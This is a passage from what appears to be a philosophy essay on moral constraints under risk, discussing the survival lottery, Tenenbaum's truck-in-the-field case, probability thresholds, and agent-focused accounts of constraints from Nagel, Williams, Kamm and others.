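| The million children whom the disease threatens | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
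| A million older children, to protect babies | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |
| A hundred older children, to protect babies | 1 in 100 | None |

A utilitarian who counts only deaths will treat these three programmes alike. On the ex ante view, nobody has a complaint against the first. Each older child has a complaint against the second, but a baby's complaint against being left unprotected is a thousand times stronger, so we may go ahead. In the third, each older child faces ten times the risk that a baby would face without the programme, so the older children have the strongest complaints and we may not vaccinate them, even though a thousand babies will probably die as a result.

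So the separateness of persons still matters when harm is only probable, but on the ex ante view it mainly protects people from having too much of the risk concentrated on them. Nozick's argument seems to support stronger protection. Even a one-in-a-million risk burdens Daniel and gives him nothing in return, and the programme uses his body to protect other people, so if he deserves an explanation, it can't be that the programme was good for him.

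He may also deserve compensation, as well as an explanation. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualism can't explain why we should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices. If the small size of the risk fully answered Daniel's complaint on the day of the injection, his death doesn't change that. But most of us would think that a country that vaccinated him to protect its babies owed his family something.

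### The survival lottery

The ex ante explanation of why we may vaccinate Maya faces a more serious objection. If improving everyone's prospects is enough, we seem to be allowed to kill people for their organs. Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), imagines two patients, Y and Z, who will die unless one gets a new heart and the other new lungs. They propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs were available, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill that person and share out the organs.

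Suppose that in a population of a million, everyone is equally likely to need a transplant, fifty people die each year because they can't get one, and each donor can save five. The lottery would kill ten people a year and save all fifty. Everyone's annual risk of dying from the lack of a transplant or from the lottery would fall from fifty in a million to ten in a million. Anyone who cared only about Ann's survival would want her country to adopt the lottery, just as they would want her to have the vaccine.

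Harris anticipates many objections, including that people might live in fear of being picked. He answers that their chance of being picked could be lower than their present risk of dying on the roads. If someone objects that the lottery treats individuals as interchangeable, Y and Z will ask why a healthy person's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. Both answers are fair. If we judge by prospects when the scheme begins, the donor has no more of a separateness complaint than Maya. The same is true if we judge by outcomes, since both lost the only life they had while others benefited. We need some further difference to justify approving of the vaccine and rejecting the lottery.

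One proposed difference is that the doctors in the lottery know whom they are killing. Suikkanen describes a "decomposition test" that Frick and others use against rules like the lottery, such as one that forces a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful medical experiments. Even if adopting a scheme with several stages is in everyone's interest, each voluntary action in it must also be justifiable to each person at the time. The vaccine passes because every injection improves the prospects of the child who receives it. The lottery fails at the operation, because the donor is then certain to die and has nothing left to gain. If a nurse learned just before injecting Maya that the vaccine would kill her, the nurse could send her home without endangering the other children, but a surgeon who sends the donor home lets five patients die. Harris suspects that the most promising objection to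 the lottery is our commitment to a right of self-defence, and the donor does seem entitled to fight the surgeon off.

But we can redesign the lottery to pass the test. Suppose everyone receives an implant that has a ten-in-a-million chance each year of stopping their heart, after which surgeons transplant their organs. Fitting the implants improves everyone's prospects because of the transplants that follow, and taking organs from the dead harms nobody. No one ever kills a person they can identify. Yet this scheme hardly seems better than the original, so identifiability can't be the whole explanation.

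A more promising difference is that both lotteries use their victims as a means. Maya's death does nothing for the other children, and the programme would have gone better if she had lived, whereas the donor's body is what saves the patients. Harris has Y and Z reply that they don't want the donor dead. They only want a couple of organs, and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. That shows they bear him no malice, but they could still be using him. Nozick's complaint was about using one person for the benefit of others, and taking someone's heart clearly does that, even if the surgeon hopes the donor will somehow survive.

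If this reply succeeds, though, the separateness of persons no longer explains why the lottery is wrong. Imagine a machine that diverts a deadly gas from five randomly chosen rooms of a hotel into one other randomly chosen room. Every guest is safer with the machine than without it, and the death of the guest in the sixth room contributes nothing to the rescue. Many people who reject the lottery would allow the machine, as they allow turning a trolley onto a side-track. The machine's victim is as separate from the people it saves as the donor is from the patients. The two schemes differ in how they involve the victim, and Kamm's inviolability or a rule about the agent's intentions might explain that difference at least as well as separateness could.

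If parents may accept the vaccine for Maya but may not enter her in the survival lottery, neither her consent nor her prospects can explain why. She was a child and agreed to nothing. Her parents agreed to the vaccine for her because it improved her chances of growing up, and joining the lottery would improve them too. Consent could matter for people who join the lottery themselves. Singer suggests in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977) that they could form a kind of mutual benefit society whose risks and benefits fall only on members. If they knew what they were agreeing to, he thinks it would be difficult to say that killing them later infringed their rights. This would answer Nozick's objection to forcing sacrifices on people, at least for members who don't change their minds when the computer picks them.

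## A truck crossing a field where children may be playing

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) starts from the following case and varies it. You have a truckload of wheat to sell in the next town, which is only a few miles away, but the roads are so poor that the trip takes days. You could drive straight across the farmland, but local children often run around there, and your truck rides too high for you to see them.

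You may not take the shortcut across the field to sell wheat. In July, when the children are on holiday and more of them are in the fields, you still may not, and it would be absurd to argue that the higher risk had made the trip permissible. Tenenbaum thinks you may not cross in July even if the truck is carrying food to a famine and may arrive too late by road. During the September harvest, the children must keep out of the fields and adults strictly enforce the rule, so you are very confident, though not certain, that nobody is there. If you are carrying famine relief then, Tenenbaum thinks you ought to cross, and news that the famine has got worse could not weaken that duty.

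The chance of hitting a child clearly matters. But "do not kill" doesn't specify a level of risk, and when you turn off the road you don't know whether you are about to kill someone. It isn't obvious how a constraint could take account of the change in that chance from July to September.

### Any risk or only certainty

A constraint could ignore probability in two ways, and neither works. If it forbids every act that might kill, you may not cross the field in September. You also may not take the road, because a child could run into it, or cook dinner at home, because that could start a fire. Lee-Stronach calls this the Paralysis Problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If the constraint forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing. You could cross in July if enough people were starving, and you could push the man off the bridge, because there is always some chance that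 he would survive the fall.

Nozick raised the difficulty for theories of rights in 1974. In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thinks Nozick's argument has an answer, but that a different one shows that a morality based on rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily.

The dilemma is worst for people who believe in absolute constraints. If you think a constraint gives way to large enough benefits, you can say that smaller benefits are enough when the risk is small. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolutists have no comparable answer. They might try to avoid the dilemma by forbidding only intentional killing. You don't intend to hit a child in any version of the truck case, so the absolute constraint wouldn't apply, and you could weigh the danger against the famine.

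Huemer replies that you can intend to harm someone without being sure that the person is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he did not care whether the people below were innocent, so harming innocent people was not part of his plan. Absolutists would presumably answer that he intended to harm those people and had good reason to believe they were innocent. But then they have to say how good the reason must be, which is a question about probability.

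### A cut-off somewhere in between

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a different case. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You may shoot him if he is doing it on purpose, but if he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent, and the absolutists they discuss would forbid it. You can't tell which he is. The natural compromise is to set a cut-off and permit shooting if the probability that he is innocent falls below it.

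Suppose the cut-off is 10 per cent, and there is a second skier on another slope, above another ten people. Each skier has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, so the rule allows you to shoot each one, considered alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent. If we treat shooting both as a single course of action, that chance is over the cut-off, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both even though it allows each shot.

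Huemer thinks this violates a principle that he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then you may do both. The "whether or not" excludes cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both, because the first cut changes what the second will do. But shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent.

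Many absolutists would let you shoot even an innocent skier who was about to kill people, so Huemer relies more on criminal trials. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below one in 10,000, a thousandth of the cut-off, the rule would allow each verdict. But it would forbid having the courts, because if the chance were just below that limit in each of a million convictions, we should expect about a hundred innocent people to go to prison.

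Counting past risks against later ones also has strange results. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might have to be 99 per cent sure next time, while a new juror would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the pair of shots breaks no constraint. As Tenenbaum explains their view, constraints come from the claims of particular people. Each skier has a claim against you, but the two don't form a combined person who has a claim that the total risk stay below 10 per cent. Likewise, each defendant can insist that the court be almost certain of his guilt, but nobody can insist that the courts never make a mistake.

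The separateness of persons supports this reply well, just as it supports justifying a vaccine to each child by that child's own prospects. An agent-focused theorist can't use the reply so easily, because the same person fires both shots. If the constraint exists because of that person's relation to the killings they commit, it is natural to consider all of those killings together, and the uneven standards for jurors no longer look like a mistake.

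But the reply also permits some terrible acts. Huemer describes a soldier in a just war who could end it in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Chance of killing at least one innocent person | Innocent deaths on average | Highest risk to any innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | About 0.1 | 10.1% |
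| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are either all innocent or all combatants | 10% | 50 | 10% |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants | 100% | 1,000,000 | 10% |

If nobody may be exposed to more than a 10 per cent risk, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. Changing the cut-off doesn't help, because we can adjust the figures to match.

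Tenenbaum gives an even simpler counterexample. You want to drive to a shop for running shoes, but officials warn you that driving will release a virus from your car that will spread around the world and almost certainly kill exactly one person within the hour. Each of seven billion people faces a one-in-seven-billion risk, which would be small enough to permit any ordinary drive. But you obviously may not go, because you know there will be a particular person who dies and who has a claim against you.

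A cut-off is also hard to justify even with only one possible victim. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why acting on a .27 probability of breaking a constraint should be acceptable when acting on a .28 probability is forbidden. Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, raise the same objection. None of the three rationales explains why such a small difference would matter so much. Inviolability comes in degrees, but a cut-off would only be part of a description of how inviolable people are. It wouldn't explain why their protection ends at that number.

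Tarsney tries to derive the probability threshold instead of choosing it. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If promises bind absolutely, keeping one is better than seeing any game, and breaking one is worse than wasting any afternoon. Tarsney compares the man's two options by their chances of turning out at least as well as each possible outcome. If the probability that the man promised is one half or more, painting has at least as good a chance as the game of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching the highest, so he has no good argument for going to the game. If the probability is lower, the game gives him a better chance of at least a fairly good outcome, and this argument against going fails.

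This makes the cut-off much less arbitrary. But the truck case has the same structure, so the argument would not rule out driving across the field to sell wheat even if the drive had a 40 per cent chance of killing a child. An absolutist who wants to forbid that needs a further principle.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the more modest idea of ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This suits a single trip in September, but it works less well for an agency that sends trucks across the fields throughout the harvest, because negligible chances on each trip may add up to a significant one over the season.

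### Multiplying wrongness by probability

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute constraints. If the certainty of killing someone gives you a reason of weight *W* against an act, then a probability *p* of killing someone gives you a reason of weight *p* × *W*. A large enough benefit can outweigh either reason.

For example, let *W* be the weight of saving a hundred lives. If crossing in September has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, you need to save more than 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 lives on average to justify it. If the chance in July is one in ten, you need to save more than ten. The puzzle about the skiers also disappears. To justify shooting one skier, you need to save more than 0.09 × 100 = 9 lives, and you save ten. To justify shooting both, you need to save more than 18, and you save twenty.

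This works smoothly, but it makes Tenenbaum's verdict about July depend on how many people the food would save. If it would save eleven, then on this view you should drive through a field where you have a one-in-ten chance of killing a child.

This result fits Barbara Fried's argument in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*. She argues that critics of cost-benefit analysis who say we must take due care not to harm others either don't say how much care is due or end up weighing costs against benefits themselves. She partly blames their examples. In trolley problems the victims are identifiable and the deaths are certain, and she thinks these features drive people's reactions. Ordinary questions about regulation lack these features, and she thinks people who reject cost-benefit analysis generally have no clear intuitions about them.

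The truck case partly answers that last point, since the children are unidentified and their deaths are uncertain, yet most people still have firm opinions about July and September. Her main criticism is harder to answer. Weighting a child's death as a hundred lives is very different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would count it as one. But once we have fixed the weight, we decide what to do by adding and comparing, as Fried says.

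Tenenbaum objects that deontologists have no reason to multiply by probability. If your goal is to get as much of something as possible, it makes sense to discount each option by its chance of success, as an investor does. But someone who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful isn't trying to minimize disrespect. She may doubt that a one-in-ten chance of saying something false is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie, although Lazar believes something like this about killing.

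Of the three rationales, an agent-focused one fits the investor's reasoning most easily. If morality gives you the aim of not killing anyone, you can pursue that aim with more or less chance of success. Kamm's case of the bomb you set yourself is a problem for this rationale, because killing one person to stop the bomb would serve the same aim. On the separateness rationale, we can discount each person's complaint by its probability, but we have no reason to add the results. Inviolability may explain why *W* is so large, but not why the protection should shrink in exact proportion to the risk.

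You can multiply the weight of a killing by its probability and still keep an absolute constraint. Lee-Stronach shows that this works if benefits count for less when they compete with your duty not to wrong people. Suppose certainly killing someone counts as −100, and the benefits of an act that might kill can never count for more than 90 in total, however many people they reach. Then no benefit can justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit can justify a 20 per cent chance of killing, which counts as only −20.

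The reason for the ceiling is supposed to be that doing good has little moral value when you do it by wronging someone. You can't take much credit for making a whole society happy if you do it by torturing a child. Lee-Stronach combines this idea with an agent-focused view of morality, and the idea does seem to be about the agent. The people who get the food are just as well fed whichever way the truck came, so from their point of view there is no reason to count the thousandth life saved for less than the first. The ceiling also creates its own cut-off, since no benefit is enough at any probability above 90 per cent, and we can ask why the figure is 90 rather than 80.

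Lee-Stronach also describes a stricter alternative, which requires you to choose the act with the least expected wrongdoing and lets you consider benefits only to break ties. This avoids paralysis, because some option always carries the least risk. But if the September field were even slightly more dangerous to children than the road, you would have to take the road and let the town starve, unless failing to feed people also counted as wronging them.

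### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks crossing the field is a different act from killing, and that different rules apply to it. In his view, all these proposals rest on the mistaken assumption that it is a killing that may or may not happen.

His argument starts from the idea that moral rules govern what people do intentionally, and that you can usually do something intentionally only if you know that you can do it. You might remember promising your wife something this morning but have forgotten what, and your best guess is that you promised to buy yogurt. If you can't find out, you can no longer set out to keep your promise. You can still buy yogurt to reduce the risk of letting her down, but that is a different act, not the act of keeping your promise with a probability of 0.3, and whether you ought to do it is a separate question.

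If you drive across the field knowing that you will run over a child, you are killing a child. If you drive across in July, you are endangering children. If you drive across in September, you expect to do no harm but can't guarantee it. Tenenbaum suggests three rules as an illustration.

1. Do not kill.
2. Do not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. You may impose trivial risks to secure small goods.

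The second rule might allow a high-speed chase to stop a murderer but not to make a rude driver apologize. The third might allow you to take a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place.

Tenenbaum denies that these are just three bands of probability. He is a below-average driver and a very bad shot, so he may be more likely to kill you by giving you a lift home than by firing at you from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering you. He also doesn't know whether white-water rafting is more dangerous for a child than being held out of a high window is for a baby. But he is confident that only holding the baby out of the window is objectionable, even if the baby enjoys it.

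Tenenbaum also argues that the boundaries between these acts are vague, as they are between most kinds of things. Suppose you are about to shoot an attacker, and a bystander is running into your line of fire. Aiming a millimetre to the east would make you very slightly less likely to hit her, but that surely can't make an impermissible shot permissible. Yet if we multiply, or use an exact cut-off, in some case a millimetre must make that difference. Tenenbaum admits that he then has to explain why a long series of millimetres can make a difference, which is a familiar and difficult problem about vague words.

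This account fits how people think about the truck, since nobody in the cab multiplies the chance of hitting a child by how bad that would be. It also explains why you should send someone ahead to look. If a rule forbids you to serve meat to vegetarians, you have to find out whether your guest is one, and learning that she grew up in Texas isn't enough. Similarly, you have to find out, if you can, whether there are children in the field.

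The account is weaker at determining which acts fall under which rule. Famine relief is a very significant good, so Tenenbaum's second rule seems to allow the July trip that he says is wrong. He could make the rule stricter, but then he would be fitting it to a verdict he had already reached.

A case about a llama raises a similar problem for Tenenbaum. Suppose you charge children to pet Larry, a llama who you know does not spit. Then you learn that one little girl is so allergic to llama saliva that she would be in agony for life if he spat on her. Now you shouldn't let her near him. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity easily explains why, because the possible harm is much greater and the probability is the same. Tenenbaum has to say that you no longer know that Larry won't spit. But you have learned nothing new about Larry, although some philosophers think that knowledge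 depends on what is at stake.

Tenenbaum argues that a risk can be permissible to take once but impermissible to take repeatedly. He imagines bringing his dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy that would be triggered only if she and the dog got stuck in a lift together. The chance is tiny, so bringing the dog is permissible. Then he gets a job as the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but the risk adds up over many rides, so bringing the dog every day is impermissible. He could honestly call it a tragic coincidence if the colleague fell ill after his one visit, but not if she fell ill while he was bringing the dog to work every day.

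So Tenenbaum rejects Huemer's principle, at least for long series of acts. You may be permitted to do each of a thousand things but not all of them. If each September crossing has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a child, a thousand crossings have about a 10 per cent chance, so contracting to make them all is different from making one emergency trip. Tenenbaum compares this to cycling. It can make sense to cycle through heavy traffic to one concert, but not to cycle to a job at the concert hall for ten years.

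That seems right about cycling and dogs. He treats the courts differently because setting up a system of justice is a different kind of act from convicting a defendant, whereas firing six revolvers with one bullet in each is much the same as firing one with four bullets in its six chambers. But it isn't clear how to tell when a series of acts adds up to a new kind of act, except by asking whether we are willing to accept the total risk.

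An agent-focused rationale suits Tenenbaum's rules because they apply to what people do intentionally. Inviolability suits them too. Part of your status could be that others may not kill you, and another part that they may not endanger you for minor purposes, and we need not derive the second from the first by arithmetic. This is close to what we had to add to Kamm's account to explain the wrong done to Ines on the train. But if endangering is a separate kind of act, we need a separate argument that a constraint applies to it. Tenenbaum says that the wrongness of imposing a risk must be connected to the wrongness of the harm if it occurs, but this leaves open how much of the original constraint carries over. The separateness of persons is less useful here, because the children in the field are separate people in both months.

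### Harm that would need explaining

Martin Smith (not the Smith of the skier case) keeps the cut-off but changes what it measures. Like McCarthy with his million-chamber revolver, he compares an everyday risk with a very safe game of Russian roulette. Making toast could burn down a neighbour's house, but the game uses one bullet among so many revolvers that it is less likely to kill than the toaster is.

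McCarthy thought the difference lay in the roulette player's intention to impose a risk. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken, and who agrees to play Russian roulette on his neighbour if someone makes him toast. He only wants toast, like anyone who uses a toaster, but what he does is hardly better than playing for fun. If a man instead switches on his toaster hoping to burn his neighbour's house down, his motive is nasty, but the neighbour may not break his fingers to stop him.

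Smith thinks the real difference is in whether the death would need a special explanation. If the neighbour died in a fire, we would want to know how making toast could have led to that, including whether the wiring was faulty, whether there was a gas leak, and why nobody put the fire out. A death in the game would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in that one. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation in terms of something other than the act.

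Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. If a fatal toaster fire occurs only in situations seven ranks less normal than the most normal ones in which someone makes toast, the death has an abnormality of seven. A death from Russian roulette has an abnormality of zero, however many revolvers there are. Smith proposes that we have a right against others acting in ways that could harm us, unless the harm would be abnormal enough.

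His idea fits the truck case well. In July, children are always running around in the field, so if the driver hit one, nobody would need to ask how it happened. In September, people would ask how the child had got past the adults. His idea therefore distinguishes the two trips without assigning a probability to either.

The puzzle about combining risks also disappears. For some child to be killed, a particular child must be killed. So if it would be abnormal for any given child to die, it would be just as abnormal for at least one child to die. Abnormality, unlike probability, doesn't add up as the number of children or trips increases.

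That is also the main weakness of the view. In one of Smith's cases, someone dumps a toxic chemical in a river above a million people. Fences and penalties keep them away from the water, so any poisoning would need explaining. Still, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one person gets past the fences and is harmed. On Smith's view, dumping the chemical may infringe nobody's rights. He suggests that anyone who still thinks the dumping is worse than endangering a single neighbour should appeal to something other than rights. But if an agency sent ten thousand trucks across the fields every September and usually killed a child, it would be odd to tell the parents that nobody's rights had been infringed because each death was so surprising. Smith mentions that we could also recognize a right against high probabilities of harm. That would protect a child who faced a high risk herself,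 but not a million people who each faced a small one, and it would bring back the question of where to put the cut-off.

Smith's tentative explanation of the right focuses on the agent. If making toast leads to a death only because of a gas leak that nobody knew about, the person who made it isn't fully responsible. The roulette player is fully responsible, whatever the odds were. This difference is a plausible reason for agents to care about abnormality, but it is much harder to find a reason for victims to care. A child who dies in September loses exactly what a child who dies in July loses, even though her death requires more explanation.

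### Paying for the damage

A last way to avoid paralysis is to accept McCarthy's view that every risk infringes a right, but let small benefits justify small risks and require compensation for every infringement. Sune Holm examined this strategy in 2016 and concluded that McCarthy's proposal brings the paralysis back.

If people owed something for every risk they impose, you would owe a tiny sum to each person you drove past, and nobody could keep track of such debts, let alone pay them. A rule that required payment only when someone was hurt would remove those debts, but Holm compares this to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. People who imposed a risk but hurt no one would pay nothing, even though on this view they infringed the same right as those who did hurt someone.

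Fried identifies a deeper problem, which is that compensation addresses who should pay if a dangerous activity goes wrong, not whether people should be free to engage in it. She thinks legal theorists confuse these questions because negligence law decides both at once. A state could forbid an activity and let the victims' insurers pay for any accidents, or allow it and make the people who engage in it pay for everything. Much regulation, such as building codes and drug licensing, takes effect before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on compensation.

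A duty to compensate fits some of the rationales for constraints. Nozick complained that the person we sacrifice gets nothing in return, and money can partly answer that complaint when the harm is a broken fence or a broken leg. An agent-focused theory can explain why the driver should pay rather than a richer stranger. Inviolability supports the duty least, because it concerns what others may do to you, and a later payment doesn't change that. But none of this helps you decide whether to drive across the field. You shouldn't, even if the relief agency set aside money for the children's families before the truck left.

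## The bomb-maker and the two careless drivers

If you drive across the field and hit a child, you have killed someone, but you haven't if another driver does it, even if you could have stopped him. Agent-focused explanations of constraints start from this difference, but their defenders disagree about whether your special relation is to the harm you cause, the harm you aim at or what you choose to do. Someone who deliberately shoots a stranger dead causes the harm, aims at it and chooses the act, so the disagreement is easy to overlook until we consider cases where the outcome is uncertain.

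### Being guided by evil

Before he wrote about inviolability, Thomas Nagel defended an explanation based on what people aim at. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), he imagines that you crash your car on a lonely road and your passengers need a hospital. In the only house nearby, an old woman is looking after her grandchild. She has a car, but she doesn't believe your story and locks herself in the bathroom. You can't find the keys. You realize she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the bathroom door.

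Twisting a child's arm is a much smaller evil than your friends' failing to reach a hospital, yet it is hard not to see the choice as a serious dilemma. Nagel concludes that there must be a special reason against twisting the arm, based on the difference between aiming at a result and foreseeing it. When you aim at something, you adjust what you do in order to get it. If the child doesn't cry out, you twist harder or try the other arm. His pain is a reason to stop, but you treat it as a reason to continue. Nagel thinks that evil is by definition something that should repel us, so a person who aims at it, even as a means, is "guided by evil" and swims "head-on against the normative current".

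On this account, the constraint covers harm that you aim at or deliberately let someone else inflict for your purposes, but not harm that you only foresee. Nagel says foreseen harm may still be objectionable for the impersonal reason that it is bad for anyone to suffer it.

Nagel also considers the objection that you would be guided by good, since you would twist the arm only to save your friends. This seems right if you look at your choice from outside, as a choice between two states of the world. But you also act from your own point of view, and from there your immediate aim is to cause pain. He calls this a "true philosophical dilemma" and doesn't claim to resolve it. So he explains very well why twisting the arm feels terrible, but is less successful at showing that you must not do it.

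Mack (1989) raises a further problem, self-defence, in *Moral Individualism*. If you punch an attacker and he keeps coming, you punch harder, so harm guides your action just as it does with the child. Unless pacifists are right, aiming at harm can't be enough to make an act wrong. Nagel could reply that the attacker has made himself liable to harm and the child hasn't. That is surely true, but it is a fact about the victims, not about the agent's aim.

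### Integrity and regret

*The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) quotes Bernard Williams's best-known example. A traveller called Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

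A utilitarian thinks Jim should obviously accept. Williams objected that utilitarianism deprives people of their integrity, because it doesn't let them act on the commitments that make them who they are.

Integrity can't easily explain a constraint, though. In a passage that Mack (1998) quotes in *Deontic Restrictions Are Not Agent-Relative Restrictions*, Shelly Kagan argues that if killing one person to save two is justified, the killer sacrifices no moral integrity. So we must know that the killing is wrong before we can say that it damages the killer's integrity. Someone who lets nineteen people die to protect his integrity also seems too concerned with himself. Mack points out that the villagers are begging Jim to accept, and thinks that refusing would be self-indulgent. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) describes this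 kind of criticism as an objection to caring about one's own "moral purity". It recommends appealing instead to what agents are accountable for, but admits that the objection seems at first to apply to that idea too.

Williams's remarks about regret are more persuasive. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, discusses Williams's example of a truck driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when he hits and kills a child who darts out in front of him. Williams thinks we would expect this driver to feel something like self-reproach, although he did nothing wrong. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. A passenger might be just as sad about the child, but it would be strange for her to feel agent-regret.

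Agent-regret suggests that people have a special relation to the deaths they cause, whether or not they are at fault, but it is not a reliable guide to what morality forbids. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* mentions David Enoch's suggestion that we often feel something similar when our country or someone we love does something terrible. Even if so, we do not break a constraint when our brother commits a murder.

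### A bomb you planted yourself

Suppose you planted a bomb that will kill five people. You now regret it, but you can stop the bomb only by killing a sixth person, who has nothing to do with it. Kamm told Voorhoeve that this case led her to reject the agent-focused answers of Williams and Nagel. You are the only killer in it, so if you kill the sixth person, you will have killed one person, and if you don't, you will have killed five. Someone who aimed to kill as few people as possible would kill him. Kamm thought that you may not kill him, so "it would be me" can't be the whole explanation of the constraint.

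Thomson described a similar case, in which a doctor has caused organ failure in five patients and can save them only by cutting up a healthy patient. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, reports that Thomson concluded the doctor has no more right to do this than any other doctor, even though he will have killed the five if they die.

It does matter that you made the bomb. *Letting Climate Change* discusses a woman who has poisoned a pot of tea. She can save either her victim or two strangers drowning in a pond. Intuitively, she ought to save her victim. One possible explanation is that letting yourself kill someone is morally the same as killing them. But suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can warn them in time only by running over and killing an innocent stranger. If the explanation were correct, she would be choosing between killing two people and killing one,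 and she should run the stranger over. That is very hard to believe. So people have a special duty to stop the threats they create, but they may not use every available means to do so.

A defender of the agent-focused view could say that you should aim not to kill anyone now, rather than to minimize your killings over a lifetime. You planted the bomb yesterday, so the only killing you could commit today is that of the sixth person. This aim gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why someone who cares about not being a killer should care so much about when they acted.

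Nagel's account does better. You no longer want the five to die, so their deaths won't guide what you do if you let the bomb go off. But if you kill the sixth person as a means of stopping it, his death will guide what you do.

However, Kamm has other cases that cause difficulties for both replies. A trolley driver's brakes have failed and he is heading towards five people. Thomson argues that if he takes his hands off the controls, he kills the five rather than merely letting them die. Suppose he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge in front of it. Either way he kills someone now, so the reply about dates can't help, yet Kamm thinks he may not press the button. Nagel can explain why, since the driver would be using the man's body to stop the trolley. But Kamm also thinks the driver may not stop the trolley with a bomb if a flying piece of it would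 kill a bystander. That death would be only a side effect, so Nagel's constraint doesn't apply. Kamm's verdict about the bystander is less obvious than the one about the bridge, but if she is right, Nagel's constraint is too narrow even when the death is certain.

*Constraints You and Your Victims* probably gives the best reply to the bomb case. In it, Steuwer bases the constraint on the relation between an agent and the people she might harm, and argues that this explains why we may not commit one violation to prevent more of our own. His thesis treats the bomb-maker's choice as one between doing and allowing, that is, between killing someone and letting people be killed by oneself. One way to develop the idea is to say that you owe it to each person not to kill them. You wronged the five when you planted the bomb, and you now owe them a rescue, but the sixth person doesn't owe them his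 life. Killing him would wrong another person without undoing what you did to the five.

This answer is convincing about the bomb but less clearly right about the trolley driver, who on Thomson's view would be killing the five rather than letting them die. It still improves on "it would be me", because your reason to spare the sixth person is no longer concern for your own record.

### What agents and victims owe each other

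Korsgaard had already argued that the reason lies in a relation between people. She agrees with Nagel that victims are entitled to complain, but doesn't think he can explain why. If someone wants to climb Kilimanjaro and never gets round to it, you might think he is irrational, but it is none of your business. Korsgaard argues that if the reason not to harm people belonged only to the agent, whether he acted on it would be none of the victim's business either. The child whose arm you were twisting could observe that you had a reason to stop, but he couldn't demand that you act on it.

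This seems too quick, because a reason can apply only to you and still be something you owe to another person. If you promise to cook me dinner, nobody else has to cook it, but I can complain if you don't. Korsgaard might not disagree, since she accepts in a note that every reason is logically either agent-relative or agent-neutral. She objects to Nagel's view of where such reasons come from. In her view, they arise when one person asks another, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realize that you would resent it, and you can't consistently claim a protection for yourself that you deny to the person asking.

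Korsgaard also thinks Nagel puts too much emphasis on aiming at evil. Suppose you lie to people because you expect the truth would lead them to tell worse lies. You may want nothing bad for them, and may even be trying to protect them from doing wrong, but you are managing them in a way they had no chance to agree to. She follows Kant in calling this treating people as mere means.

The same idea means that Jim has to consider what the villagers are willing to accept, not just whether he avoids killing anyone himself. Shooting is easier to justify if the oldest villager steps forward and asks Jim to shoot him. If the villagers are pacifists who would rather die than have an innocent man kill for them, refusing becomes much more attractive.

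Mack denies that constraints are agent-relative. He thinks philosophers who try to derive them from the agent's own reasons lose sight of the claims of the people constraints protect. In *Moral Individualism*, he describes constraints as based, roughly, on the wrongfulness of the acts themselves and not merely on their bad results. He also thinks Kamm is probably right that duty-based theories are "agent-focused but not agent-relative", because they locate the wrong in what the agent is doing rather than in who does it.

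This fits the bomb case well. Killing the sixth person would be wrong whoever did it, and your history with the bomb doesn't change what kind of act it is. But we still need to know why it is wrong when the alternative is five deaths. If it is wrong because he has a claim not to be killed, the explanation is now victim-focused.

### Two drivers with unchecked brakes

Two drivers, Petra and Leon, remember that their brakes need checking but decide that it can wait. The next day, each car's brakes fail on a quiet street. Petra hits and kills a child who has run into the road, while Leon meets nobody and rolls to a stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a similar pair, except that those drivers forgot to have their brakes checked.

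If the special relation is to the harm people cause, Petra has it and Leon doesn't. This fits how most of us react. Nagel says in *Moral Luck* that a negligent driver who kills a child will blame himself for the death, whereas an equally negligent driver who has no need to brake suddenly should blame himself only slightly. He compares this to a parent who has left a baby in the bath. As she runs upstairs, she knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if not.

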